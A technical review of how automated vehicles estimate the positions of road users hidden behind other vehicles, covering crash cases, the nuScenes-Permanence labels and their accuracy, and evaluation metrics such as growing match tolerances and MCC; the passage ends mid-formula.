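# Locating occluded road users from perception history in automated driving: accuracy, failures and evaluation

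## What does it mean to recover a road user the vehicle can no longer see?

An automated vehicle steers using a model of the surrounding traffic, which its software updates many times a second from sensor readings. Trucks and buildings block the sensors, so road users (cars, cyclists and pedestrians) regularly disappear from the readings while they are still on the road. Recovering such a road user means estimating where it is now from what the vehicle observed earlier. The ego vehicle is the vehicle whose sensors and decisions are under discussion.

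Suppose an ego vehicle is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. Its sensors track a car approaching at 12 metres per second (about 43 km/h) for two seconds, until the car passes behind a truck stopped in the opposite turning lane. The car is then 50 metres from the point where the two paths cross. If it holds its speed, two seconds later it will be 26 metres away and will reach that point in a little over two more seconds. The ego vehicle must decide whether to turn or wait while the truck still blocks its view.

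Driving software commonly works in four stages. Detection finds objects in the current readings and gives each a position, a size and a class such as car or pedestrian. Tracking links detections over time into tracks, each a running estimate of one road user's position, motion and identity. Motion prediction extends the tracks a few seconds into the future, and planning chooses a path and speed that keep the ego vehicle clear of the predicted motion. The Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 ran a system of this type. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the system tracked each detected object, calculated its heading and velocity, and updated the motion plan to avoid conflicts.

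Every stage depends on the output of the one before. While the truck hides the car, detection returns nothing for it. If tracking then drops the track, motion prediction has nothing to extend, and the planner receives the same input as it would for an empty lane. Newer "end-to-end" systems train all the stages together as one neural network, but this does not by itself fix the problem. *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a model of the same name that keeps hidden road users in memory, shows a case in which one end-to-end system, SparseDrive, drops a road user once another vehicle hides it completely. SparseDrive then plans a path that crosses the one the hidden road user went on to take. *Detecting Invisible People* (Khurana, Dave and Ramanan, 2021) points out that some trackers keep estimating a hidden road user's position internally but leave it out of their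 output, because the estimates are noisy and the usual benchmarks penalise them heavily.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions between driverless Waymo cars and road users hidden by other vehicles. Two happened at San Francisco intersections, where a city bus hid a passenger car and, some months later, a delivery truck hid a cyclist. In the third, in Phoenix in April 2024, an SUV in the next lane hid a left-turning vehicle. Injuries were minor, and the collision reports assign no blame. The accounts don't make clear whether the sensors had detected any of these road users before they were hidden, so it is hard to tell how many of the collisions a better memory could have prevented.

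### What the sensors register

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Radar does the same with radio waves, and cameras record images. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) compares their strengths and weaknesses. Lidar locates objects accurately in three dimensions, but its points are sparse and its range is typically 50 to 150 metres. Radar reaches 200 to 300 metres and measures an object's velocity directly through the Doppler effect, but its returns are even sparser than lidar's and less precise. Camera images are good for telling a cyclist from a pedestrian but poor for judging distance.

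Software often combines sensor readings in a bird's-eye view, a flat map of the surroundings from above. This suits the problem well because a fully hidden car still has coordinates on the map, even though it has no pixels in a camera image. The error in an estimate of those coordinates can be measured in metres.

Occlusion is the blocking of the sensors' view of a road user by another object. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, give an exact definition of the region this creates. Let *O* be the part of the map that objects occupy and *V* the part within view. The occluded region *H* is whatever lies outside both:

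*H* = (not *O*) ∩ (not *V*)

Software can approximate *V* by ray casting, which means drawing straight lines outward from the sensor until each one meets an obstacle.

A road user is unobservable at a given moment if the sensors detect no evidence of it. This can happen because of occlusion, distance or a limited field of view. Papais and colleagues represent observability with an indicator that equals 1 if at least one lidar or radar return falls on the road user and 0 if none does. This is a workable proxy, though a camera may still show a road user that lidar and radar both miss.

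Unobservable is a stricter condition than undetected, as a 2023 crash shows. That October, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the robotaxi's tracking of her became intermittent two seconds before it hit her. It ran her over, stopped, and about a twentieth of a second later moved off again, dragging her some 20 feet (6 metres). Koopman calls this behaviour consistent with "forgetting" that a pedestrian was in the vicinity, but a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The crash is good evidence of the harm a lost track can cause, but weaker evidence about recovering a road user the vehicle can no longer see, because the robotaxi had current sensor data on her and the software failed to use it.

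### Seen earlier, or never seen

If a car is only partly hidden, with its bonnet sticking out past a truck, a detector can still find it in the current readings. The method in *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024) counts such partly visible vehicles as fully visible. Once the car is fully hidden, the current readings are no longer enough. Khurana and colleagues make this point about people in video, where no single frame contains the information needed to find someone who is fully hidden.

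The vehicle still has its perception history, the stored record of earlier observations, including which space the sensors saw to be empty. For the car behind the truck, this record establishes that the car exists, that it is a car, which lane it was in and how fast it was going. At an initial speed *v* and constant acceleration *a*, the car travels *vt* + ½*at*² over an occlusion duration *t* (the time since the road user was last observable). If it was moving at 12 m/s and has been hidden for two seconds, hard braking at 6 m/s² would have stopped it 12 metres past its last observed position, and accelerating at 2 m/s² would have carried it 28 metres. If it kept to its lane, the car is therefore somewhere on a 16-metre stretch of road.

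The record of empty space narrows the car's possible positions further. If the sensors have had the far end of the truck in view the whole time and nothing has come out, the car cannot be beyond it. The 2024 method just mentioned uses both kinds of record. At each step it intersects the currently occluded area with the occlusions of the previous step, so that a place the sensors have cleared is not treated as possibly occupied again just because it becomes hidden. It also keeps track of a vanished vehicle by adding its predicted position to the occluded zone.

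If a cyclist was already behind the truck when the ego vehicle arrived, the vehicle has no last position, speed or direction to work from, and as far as it can detect, there may well be no one there. The record of empty space still helps a little by shrinking the region where someone could be. Early planners assumed the worst. *Don't double it* (Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an infinitely long vehicle emerging from the occlusion at maximum speed, an assumption that can leave a car deadlocked in dense traffic. The paper's own model uses the movements of visible road users as indirect evidence of hidden ones. A car that brakes sharply before a crossing may be braking for a pedestrian, but it may equally be braking for a queue or a parking space. Wang and colleagues limit the probability of a collision with anyone who might be there, without using a position.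 *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) describes precise prediction of hidden trajectories as a significant challenge even for learned methods, because the blind zones are unobservable.

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. The child suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its system detected the child as soon as they began to emerge, according to a statement reproduced in McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026). That appears to have been the first detection, in which case the car had no earlier track to remember. The US road-safety regulator's question, set out in NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), is therefore whether the car exercised appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time.

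Some methods, such as the planner by Nyberg and colleagues, cover both situations. The planner keeps one set of possible states for everything outside the field of view and adds road users to it when they pass out of sight. The set starts from a measured position and speed for the car and from the whole hidden region for the cyclist.

### Where it is, where it will be, and whether it is the same car

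Recovery means giving the ego vehicle the hidden car's current position while the truck still blocks the view. Two related tasks are also often called tracking through occlusion, but neither provides that position.

Re-identification happens after the road user reappears. When a car comes out from behind the truck, the software decides whether it is the same car that went behind it. This is often enough for someone analysing a recording, who can link the tracks from before and after the occlusion and fill in the gap. Khurana and colleagues observe that this convenience has encouraged a large subfield and may be one reason why work on invisible objects lagged. But an ego vehicle halfway through its turn needs to know where the car is while it is still hidden.

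A single model can also handle the two abilities separately. *iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026) freezes the stored appearance of a hidden object so that the model can recognise it later, and uses a separate component to update its position while it is hidden. The paper also scores recognition and position separately. In rendered videos of geometric objects that cover and carry one another, iSEE matched a reappearing object to its old identity after 86% of occlusions, against 32% for the model it builds on. These figures measure only recognition, so a model could score 100% without correctly locating any object while it was hidden.

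Forecasting predicts where a car will be in, say, three seconds. It is closer to recovery than re-identification is, and Khurana and colleagues treat the hidden position as a short-term forecast from the last observation. Unlike an ordinary forecast, theirs can use everything else visible in the current frame to rule positions out. But a motion predictor that starts from the list of currently tracked road users predicts nothing for a car missing from that list. If the car stays on the list, a three-second forecast made after two seconds of occlusion extends five seconds past the last measurement. Any error in the car's estimated present position carries over into everything the planner receives.

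Recovery also requires more than object permanence. Papais and colleagues state the condition for permanence as follows: if a road user was observable earlier and is unobservable now, the model must still hold some representation of it. A representation 30 metres from the real car would satisfy that condition but be of little use to a vehicle about to turn.

### Two datasets and the size of the problem

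Researchers score an estimate by comparing it with ground truth, the reference position accepted as correct. Most of the evidence comes from two collections of recorded driving. Caesar and colleagues' nuScenes contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. Human annotators drew boxes around the objects in two frames per second of recording. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, described in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), contains more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from six US cities, with positions ten times per second. An automatic system produced those positions offline, with access to the whole recording, and a "valid" flag marks the time steps that have a measurement. Where range or occlusion prevented a measurement, the dataset may contain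 no reference position.

Neither nuScenes nor the Waymo dataset was built with long occlusions in mind, as the rules of their standard tasks show. A nuScenes detector may use only the last half second of sensor data. The Waymo forecasting task, as described in *RetroMotion* (2025), provides one second of past states and requires predictions up to eight seconds ahead. A car that went behind a truck two seconds ago would normally be missing from both inputs. The nuScenes tracking task, however, allows all data since the scene began.

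Papais and colleagues find that about 30% of the annotated objects in nuScenes are unobservable at any given time step, judged by lidar and radar returns, and that many of them are close to the ego vehicle. The figure comes from an enlarged set of 1.33 million boxes: 932,000 standard labels, 266,000 existing boxes that contain no returns and that the usual evaluation filters out, and 130,000 positions that the researchers reconstructed for periods without a label.

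The 30% combines occlusion, range and field of view, and it covers more than moving traffic. Of the reconstructed positions, 53% belong to stationary objects and 23% to the "movable" category, which in nuScenes includes traffic cones and barriers. A parked car behind a van is much easier to recover than the oncoming car behind the truck, but the figure counts them equally.

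## Where does the true position of an unseen road user come from?

To measure the error in a hidden car's estimated position, a researcher has to know where the car was. In a recorded drive, the reference positions usually come from the same sensors that could no longer detect it. For years the main benchmarks therefore left out hidden road users, so they could not be used to test how well a system locates them.

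### Why the usual benchmarks could not test recovery

Caesar and colleagues labelled an object in nuScenes for as long as at least one lidar or radar point fell on it. To save time, the annotators interpolated some boxes instead of drawing them by hand, according to *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective that Caesar co-wrote. Interpolation can put a box in a frame where the sensors registered nothing there, for instance because a van passed in front of a cyclist for a second. The published data still contain these empty boxes, but the scoring software removes them.

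In *Possible issues with annotations*, vatsal-shah (2020) reported boxes that seemed to have no car in them. A maintainer of the dataset replied that such cases are hard to pin down, because the object may still be there and only be hidden for a moment. The detection and tracking challenges therefore ignore every box without a return. The maintainer added that some later datasets are stricter and label only objects with at least five lidar points.

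This rule is sensible for testing a detector, which can't be expected to find what the sensors did not register, but it penalises correct recovery. If a tracker keeps reporting the car behind the truck in exactly the right place, the report counts as a false detection because the reference box has been removed. *Offline Tracking with Object Permanence* (Liu and Caesar, 2023) describes a further problem in the tracking challenge. After removing the empty boxes, the scoring code fills each gap in the reference track with a straight line. A tracker that correctly follows a car round a bend behind a building can then lose marks because its positions don't match that line.

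The same filter is common in training. MMDetection3D, an open-source toolkit for 3D detection, generally treats a box as valid only if it contains at least one lidar or radar point. Training only on valid boxes excludes road users that are present but return no lidar or radar points.

### How nuScenes-Permanence fills the gaps

Papais and colleagues published nuScenes-Permanence, their enlarged set of nuScenes labels, in July 2026. They added positions from three sources to the 932,000 standard boxes and recorded the source of each added position.

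Most of the additions are the 266,000 empty boxes left over from the original annotation.

When a road user disappeared and reappeared within the same scene, their software interpolated its path. It fitted a smooth path between the last sighting and the next, using the position, heading and speed at each and a motion model with constant turn rate and constant acceleration. This produced only 11,000 boxes, presumably because the annotators had already interpolated across most such gaps.

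Two sightings of a road user don't determine its position between them. Suppose the sensors last detect a car at 12 m/s and detect it again four seconds later, 36 metres further on, at 6 m/s. A steady slowdown fits both sightings and puts the car 21 metres along after two seconds. But the driver could also have held 12 m/s for a second and a half, braked hard for one second and then continued at 6 m/s. The car would then have been about 23 metres along after two seconds, making the interpolated label about two metres short.

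Some road users did not reappear before the 20-second scene ended, so there was no later sighting to help locate them. Papais and colleagues extrapolated 119,000 such positions, mostly with a forecasting model adapted from SparseDrive. Its inputs include the road user's last observed motion, the labelled positions of other objects, and a map of lanes, road edges, crosswalks and stop signs. It predicts six seconds ahead in half-second steps. A simple equation of motion replaces the model wherever the forecaster's confidence is low, and for objects that are standing still or nearly so, which keeps parked cars from drifting down the road. A final check rejects or trims paths with implausible jumps in speed, abrupt changes of heading or, for vehicles, large departures from the drivable area.

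Papais and colleagues added 396,000 boxes to the original 932,000, an increase of about 42%. They report the growth as 30%, which is the added boxes' share of the new total of 1.33 million. More than nine in ten of the roughly 130,000 positions that the software generated are extrapolations.

### How accurate the generated positions are

Papais and colleagues checked the generated labels with a holdout test. They took stretches in which a road user was visible, deleted its positions, reconstructed them with the same procedure and measured how far the reconstructed positions were from the original labels. They weighted the results to match the mix of object classes, durations and types of motion among the generated labels. The 90th percentile in the table below is the value that nine out of ten errors fall below.

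| Generated labels | Share | Mean error | 90th percentile | Within 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden 0–2 s | 43% | 0.14 m | 0.33 m | 97% |
| Hidden 2–4 s | 33% | 0.52 m | 1.41 m | 89% |
| Hidden 4–6 s | 24% | 1.11 m | 3.22 m | 84% |
| Stationary | 53% | 0.05 m | 0.14 m | 100% |
| Moving straight | 31% | 1.09 m | 2.92 m | 79% |
| Turning | 16% | 0.85 m | 1.95 m | 87% |
| All | 100% | 0.50 m | 1.04 m | 92% |

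The labels are very accurate for the first two seconds. After that the error grows quickly, and the largest errors grow faster than the average. An error of 3.2 metres along the lane changes the arrival time of a car doing 12 m/s by only about a quarter of a second, which an ego vehicle could tolerate with a comfortable gap but not with a tight one.

The labels have a mean error of half a metre overall, but stationary objects pull this figure down. For moving objects, the mean is about 1 metre. Objects moving straight have larger errors than turning ones, possibly because they tend to be faster, so a small error in speed leads to a larger error in position.

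The published breakdown doesn't combine occlusion duration with motion, so it gives no error figure for a moving car that has been hidden for several seconds, which is the case that matters most at a junction. As a rough estimate, if about half of the labels at four to six seconds are also stationary, the moving ones must have a mean error of around 2.3 metres to produce the reported mean of 1.11 metres.

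The test also did not measure the error for the 266,000 empty boxes, which are two thirds of everything added. Papais and colleagues still count them among the most accurate labels, and they may well be right, since the annotators could often see the object before and after the gap. In addition, the forecaster learned from visible tracks in both the official training and validation scenes, and Papais and colleagues do not mention holding out a separate set of tracks for the test. If the masked stretches came from those same scenes, the forecaster had already trained on the answers, and its errors on truly hidden road users will be larger than the test found.

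### What the labels leave open

An extrapolated label is a forecast, so scoring a model against it means comparing one forecast with another. Suppose the oncoming car brakes to a stop behind the truck and stays there until the recording ends. A forecaster that assumes constant speed will place the label 48 metres along the car's path after four seconds, although the car stopped after 12 metres. A model that makes the same assumption will match the label and be scored as correct, despite being 36 metres off. BeyondSight and the forecaster could plausibly share such errors, because both are adapted from SparseDrive and BeyondSight is trained on the forecaster's output.

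Papais and colleagues reply that the forecaster works only offline, so BeyondSight can't use it while driving. They also widen the matching tolerance as the occlusion lengthens, in line with the reconstruction errors. This keeps a good estimate from being marked wrong because the label is a metre or two off, but it can't expose an error shared by the model and the label. Separate scores for interpolated and extrapolated labels would help, and the recorded sources make them possible, but the main results pool all the hidden road users.

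Papais and colleagues also acknowledge that the benchmark does not cover sudden stops, turns and changes of intention behind an occluder. It covers road users whose motion is roughly continuous, and the check that rejects abrupt changes of heading further biases the labels toward such motion. The excluded cases are some of the most important for an ego vehicle waiting to turn. The oncoming car may have pulled into a side street, leaving the way clear, or a cyclist may have stopped in the path of the turn.

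The holdout test gives some idea of the reconstruction error, since it compares the reconstructions with what visible road users really did. At four to six seconds, one label in ten was more than 3.2 metres off. Hidden road users could be harder to reconstruct than visible ones if occlusions tend to occur at busy junctions, where drivers brake and turn more. The weighting can only partly correct for that, because it relies on knowing how many of the hidden road users were turning or standing still, and for extrapolated positions that information comes from the labels being checked.

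Some road users in the hidden set may not have been hidden, because the benchmark judges this by lidar and radar returns alone. In the exchange with vatsal-shah, the maintainer pointed to a red car and a blue car that appeared in the camera images but had no lidar points on them. The nuScenes lidar sits well above the cameras, so it also registers some vehicles that the cameras can't see. Fong and colleagues acknowledge that this penalises camera-only methods unfairly.

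The mismatch matters for BeyondSight because it uses only cameras. Some of its apparent recoveries could be ordinary detections of cars that the lidar missed. Papais and colleagues describe their definition as an approximation taken from nuScenes, and they do not report a separate score for road users that the cameras had lost too. SparseDrive, which is also camera-only, scored zero on the unobservable set after training on the standard labels, which suggests that the problem is small. But standard training does not reward a detector for reporting a car without lidar or radar points, so SparseDrive may have learned to ignore such cars even when the cameras could see them. The visibility attribute that nuScenes annotators attached to each box might help to separate the cars that were visible to the cameras from those that were not.

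### Using what happened afterwards

Unlike an ego vehicle, someone labelling a recording can also use what happened after the occlusion, and Liu and Caesar built a system that does this. An ordinary tracker first produces track fragments, many of which end at an occlusion. A matching model then matches fragments from before and after the gap, based on how the vehicles were moving and how the lanes connect. Finally, a completion model fills in the position and heading at each missing time step, using a lane map to help the path follow the road.

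In their main test of the completion model, Liu and Caesar masked six seconds of a vehicle's track and supplied the two seconds on either side. The average error over the gap was 0.667 metres with the lane map and 0.705 metres without it. The tracks came from the nuScenes motion-prediction set, which leaves out stationary vehicles, according to the dataset comparison by Ettinger and colleagues. The result can therefore be fairly compared with the error of about 1 metre for moving objects in nuScenes-Permanence, where most generated labels were fixed at only one end of the gap and many of the gaps were shorter. The two tests cover different object classes and average their errors differently, so the comparison is loose, but it supports the view that a second sighting greatly improves accuracy. Adding the lane map reduced the error by only 4 centimetres.

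This method cannot label a road user that never comes back into view, and Liu and Caesar applied it only to vehicles, so hidden pedestrians and cyclists still need another source of labels. It also depends on matching the right fragments, because a wrong match produces a track that no vehicle followed. With clean, human-labelled tracks and gaps of 1.5 to 12.5 seconds, the matching model was correct 90.3% of the time, compared with 58.7% for picking whichever fragment lay closest to a constant-speed prediction.

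The automatic labels in the Waymo dataset also use lidar data recorded after the moment being labelled. A detector proposes boxes in each lidar frame, a tracker links them, and a refinement network then adjusts every box using the lidar points from the object's whole track. Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026), in *AutoWorld*, note that tracks in the Waymo data and in the planning dataset nuPlan can continue while the road user is hidden from the ego vehicle's sensors. They used ray casting on a flat map to count the time steps at which a labelled road user was behind an obstacle.

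This yields far more hidden positions than nuScenes could, without extra labelling, but their quality is uncertain. A road user behind an obstacle on a flat map may still be visible to a roof-mounted lidar looking over a low car, in which case the label is based on a measurement. If the lidar registered nothing, the labelling software inferred the position, which then has the same weakness as an interpolated box. Other hidden time steps have no valid position. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues used the tracks to study traffic simulation, which did not require them to check how accurate the hidden stretches were.

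### Simulators and other viewpoints

A simulator records the exact position of every object, seen or unseen, and researchers can use it to stage a sudden stop behind a truck as often as they like. Exact positions also make it possible to diagnose errors. Paudel and colleagues tested iSEE on LA-CATER, a set of rendered videos that supplies an object's true outline even when something covers it completely. This let them distinguish estimates that froze while the hidden object moved, estimates that moved while the object stayed still, and estimates that moved in the wrong direction. For real street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset released in 2012, they had to use the dataset's annotated box whenever no part of the car was visible.

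A simulator can't provide evidence of how real people behave while they are out of sight. Simulated drivers are controlled by a programmer's rules or a learned traffic model, and learned models can perform poorly in scenes with occlusion. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues divided nuPlan scenes into three equal groups by amount of occlusion. In the most occluded group, simulated traffic from a model trained only on recorded tracks had a collision rate of 58%. Their own model, which also learns from raw lidar data, had a rate of 15%. Real traffic collides far less often than either. A recovery model that does well on simulated drivers may therefore have learned patterns specific to the simulator.

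Drones record real traffic from above, where a truck doesn't hide the car behind it. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) converts one collection of drone recordings, the DeepScenario Open 3D dataset, into 1,182 scenarios for testing planners, set in four German cities and San Francisco. Drone tracks don't have the gaps found in data recorded from a car. With car-recorded data, a simulated ego vehicle that leaves the original route can enter areas that the recording car never saw, and drive through empty space where there were really other road users.

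The same tracks could serve as ground truth for recovery. The footage has no ego vehicle, so a researcher has to choose one afterwards. Canevaro and colleagues picked cars that exceeded 1 m/s at some point and never overlapped with another road user's box. To test recovery, a researcher would then cast rays from the chosen car, withhold the positions of road users it could not have seen, and compare a model's estimates with the drone's tracks. Unlike the labels in nuScenes-Permanence, these tracks would include real sudden stops and turns. But there are no lidar points or camera images from the chosen car's position, so the test would suit models that work from tracks but not those that need images, such as BeyondSight.

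A second set of sensors on the ground can measure road users that the first vehicle cannot see. *Mixed Signals* (2025) recorded the same location with lidar from three vehicles and a roadside unit, and gives each labelled box a tracking identity. If a truck hides a car from one vehicle, the roadside unit may still measure the car's position, while the first vehicle's own sensor data show exactly what information its software had. Papais and colleagues name recordings with several observers, alongside simulation, as a direction for future work. Such recordings can capture real hidden manoeuvres with measured positions, but only where another sensor had a clear view. A pedestrian standing between two parked vans may be hidden from every sensor. The accuracy of the positions also depends on aligning the clocks and coordinates of separate vehicles. For a road user moving at 12 m/s, a clock error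 of a tenth of a second shifts the reference position by 1.2 metres.

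## Which measures show whether recovery is accurate?

Once a hidden road user has a reference position, a researcher can check whether a model found the road user and how far off its estimate was. If a model reports nothing for a hidden car, there is no estimate to measure, so a score based only on positional error can be misleading.

The scoring software pairs estimates with reference positions of the same class and counts a road user as found if the distance between the two is within the matching tolerance. Caesar and colleagues measure this distance between the objects' centres on the ground plane. Other benchmarks require the boxes to overlap, so a small position error can prevent a match for a small object. If a pedestrian's box is 0.6 metres wide and the model places it 0.7 metres to one side, it doesn't overlap the true box.

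Suppose ten cars are hidden around a junction, four parked and six moving. Model A reports only the parked cars, each with an error of 0.2 metres. Model B reports all ten, with errors of 0.2 metres for each parked car and 1.5 metres for each moving one. The mean positional error is 0.2 metres for A and 0.98 metres for B. A is almost five times as accurate by this measure, even though it gives an ego vehicle waiting to turn no information about any moving car.

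The matching tolerance also limits the measured position error. If B placed one of the moving cars 30 metres from its true position, the software would count one miss and one false detection and leave the 30 metres out of the average. The nuScenes position error uses only pairs within 2 metres, so it can't exceed 2 metres.

Something similar seems to affect published results. Papais and colleagues report an average forecasting error for BeyondSight of 0.625 metres on visible road users and 0.479 metres on hidden ones. The error on hidden road users is probably lower because it covers only those the model finds, which are mostly parked or slow, rather than because the model forecasts hidden traffic better.

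One remedy comes from work on a related problem, reconstructing a car's route from its own speed and steering signals. *CANTraj* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts a missing output as an infinite error when calculating a median. It reports means only for cases in which every method gave an answer, alongside the failure rate. Under the median rule, Model A's median error is infinite because it misses six cars out of ten, while Model B's is 1.5 metres.

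### Separate scores for visible and hidden road users

Papais and colleagues divide the reference positions into those of observable and unobservable road users and calculate mAP for each group and for both together. An estimate that matches a road user in the group under test counts as a hit. The software removes estimates that match only a road user in the other group, so they don't count as false detections. The table shows how each type of estimate counts.

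| The estimate matches | Standard mAP | Observable only | Unobservable only | All road users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a visible road user | hit | hit | ignored | hit |
| a hidden road user | false | ignored | hit | hit |
| nobody | false | false | false | false |

This removes the penalty for correctly remembering the car behind the truck, but it has two side effects. If a model wrongly labels a bush as a pedestrian, the error lowers the unobservable score even though it has nothing to do with memory. If an outdated estimate of a hidden car lies close to a visible car, the software discards the estimate, so some false persistence goes uncounted in dense traffic.

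Two simpler rates are easier to interpret than mAP. Recall is the share of hidden road users that the model found. The false discovery rate is the share of the model's hypotheses about hidden road users that match nobody:

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

false discovery rate = false hypotheses / (hits + false hypotheses)

If 20 road users are hidden and a model predicts 30, 12 of which match hidden road users, its recall is 12/20 = 0.6 and its false discovery rate is 18/30 = 0.6.

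Both rates depend on how confident the model must be before a hypothesis counts. Lowering this confidence cut-off usually finds more road users but also produces more false detections. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) therefore reports hits, misses and false detections at a fixed confidence of 0.3 and a tolerance of 2 metres. It treats recall as the more critical rate for pedestrians and cyclists, because missing one is more dangerous than reporting one who isn't there. Papais and colleagues do not state the cut-off they used for their two rates.

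Papais and colleagues also break down both rates by occlusion duration, but they don't explain how they did this for the false discovery rate. A false hypothesis matches no road user, so it has no true occlusion duration. One could use the time since the model last had sensor evidence for the hypothesis. If they instead counted the same false hypotheses in every duration band, the rate would rise with duration only because fewer road users stay hidden that long.

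mAP avoids the choice of a cut-off by covering all of them. For each class, the software lowers the cut-off step by step and plots precision (the share of estimates that are correct) against recall. The area under this curve is the average precision. nuScenes discards the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10%, then averages over classes and over four tolerances: 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. An mAP of 0.25 on hidden road users therefore does not mean that a model finds a quarter of them.

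Nor does an mAP of zero mean that it finds none. SparseDrive scored zero on the unobservable group, but its nuScenes detection score there was 0.255. Half the weight of that score comes from mAP and half from errors in position, size, heading, speed and attributes such as sitting or standing:

detection score = (5 × mAP + Σ(1 − min(1, error))) / 10

If a class never reaches 10% recall, the standard rules set all its errors to 1. If that had happened in every class, the detection score would have been zero too. SparseDrive therefore seems to have matched more than a tenth of the hidden road users in at least some classes, but with precision too low to count. The matches presumably came from low-confidence boxes that happened to lie close enough.

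All these scores treat each moment separately. Suppose a car is hidden for four seconds and has eight reference positions in that time. A model that reports the car in every other frame has a recall of 0.5, and so does a model that reports it for two seconds and then stops. A planner could bridge the half-second gaps much more easily than the two-second one. Caesar and colleagues created a tracking measure for this, the longest gap duration, which is the longest time a tracker loses an object. They considered several short breaks more acceptable than missing an object for several seconds. The measure would suit recovery well if the scoring kept the positions where the object is hidden.

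### A tolerance that grows with the occlusion

To widen the matching tolerance as the occlusion lengthens, Papais and colleagues add an allowance to the usual value:

*d* = *d*₀ + α*t* + β*vt* + γ*at*²

Here *d*₀ is the standard nuScenes tolerance, *t* is the occlusion duration, and *v* and *a* are the road user's speed and acceleration when last observable. Papais and colleagues estimated α, β and γ for each class from about 1.5 million reconstructions of positions they had masked, choosing a fit meant to cover 90% of the errors.

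For pedestrians, α is 0.2641 and β is 0.1457. If a pedestrian was walking steadily at 1.4 m/s and has been hidden for four seconds, the time term adds 0.2641 × 4 = 1.06 metres and the speed term adds 0.1457 × 1.4 × 4 = 0.82 metres, so the allowance is about 1.9 metres. With a standard tolerance of 2 metres, an estimate counts as a hit if it is within 3.9 metres of the reference position. If the pedestrian had been speeding up at 0.5 m/s² when last observable, the acceleration term (γ = 0.1774) would add another 1.4 metres.

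The allowance is much larger for fast vehicles. With β at 0.1962, the speed term alone adds 7.8 metres after four seconds for a car that was moving at 10 m/s. The other terms cannot reduce this, because the fit excludes negative coefficients, so the 2-metre tolerance grows to at least 9.8 metres.

A traffic lane is typically about 3.5 metres wide, so a circle with a radius of 9.8 metres reaches almost three lanes to either side of the car. An estimate that puts the car in the wrong lane, or even on the pavement, can count as a hit. At 10 m/s, a car travels 9.8 metres in about one second, so it could reach the crossing point a second earlier or later than the estimate implies, which may decide whether there is time to turn. A hit therefore shows only that the model still places a car somewhere in that part of the junction, which isn't enough for a decision about a particular lane or gap.

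The allowance also makes mAP much less sensitive to position error. The four standard tolerances range from 0.5 to 4 metres, so a precise model scores better than a rough one. Adding 7.8 metres raises them to 8.3, 8.8, 9.8 and 11.8 metres, and an estimate 8 metres off passes all four. In a slow queue with a car every 7 metres, an estimate may also match the car ahead or behind.

The wider tolerance allows for error in the labels themselves, which is mainly a problem for the extrapolated labels, and Papais and colleagues describe using it for those. Counting hits within a fixed 2 metres on the better-measured labels would show how much of a model's score depends on the wider tolerance. It would also help to report error along the lane separately from error across it, because the first affects the arrival time and the second can put the car in the wrong lane.

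### Scoring a grid of possible positions

Some models mark points on a grid where somebody might be, instead of listing road users. MatchInformer, by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, places points 1.5 metres apart in the hidden area and estimates whether each one is occupied. Nearly all the points are empty, so a model can score very well on some common measures without being much use.

Suppose one car is hidden among 113 points, and a model flags ten of them, including the right one. That gives one true positive (TP), nine false positives (FP), 103 true negatives (TN) and no false negatives (FN). Sensitivity, or recall, is 1/1 = 1.0. Specificity, the share of empty points that the model leaves unflagged, is 103/112 = 0.92. Both are high even though precision, the share of flagged points that are correct, is only 1/10 = 0.10. A model that flagged nothing would miss the car but still classify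 99% of the points correctly.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues found this problem in an earlier model, SceneInformer, which had been judged by sensitivity and specificity. At the settings that gave high values for both, its precision averaged 0.0184, or about one correct point in 54.

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 2 × 0.10 × 1.0 / (0.10 + 1.0) = 0.18 in the example. It takes no account of the 103 empty points that the model classified correctly. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four counts:

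MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It ranges from −1 for entirely wrong answers, through 0 for random guessing, to +1 for perfect ones. In the example it is 103 / √(10 × 1 × 112 × 103) = 0.30. (The paper prints 0.28 for this case, but its own formula gives 0.30.)

The basic Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) penalises near misses severely. If the model flags only one point, 1.5 metres from the hidden car, it has missed the right point and flagged a wrong one, so the MCC is −0.01, slightly worse than guessing. The distance-tolerant form accepts a flagged point within a set distance of the road user, and its name includes that distance, as in MCC@2m. With a 2-metre tolerance, the same answer scores a perfect 1.0, so an MCC reported without its tolerance is hard to interpret.

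Rothenhäusler and colleagues calculate the coefficient for all road users in the hidden area, including those the ego vehicle has never observed. Measuring recovery would require a separate figure for those the vehicle had seen earlier.

### Taking the best of several guesses

A model may offer several possible paths for a road user, often six, because the driver could brake, turn or continue. The average displacement error (ADE) of a path is its mean distance from the true path over all time steps. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. For each road user, minADE and minFDE keep only the path with the lowest error:

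minADE = min over *k* of (1/*T*) Σ ‖*x̂*ₖ(*t*) − *x*(*t*)‖

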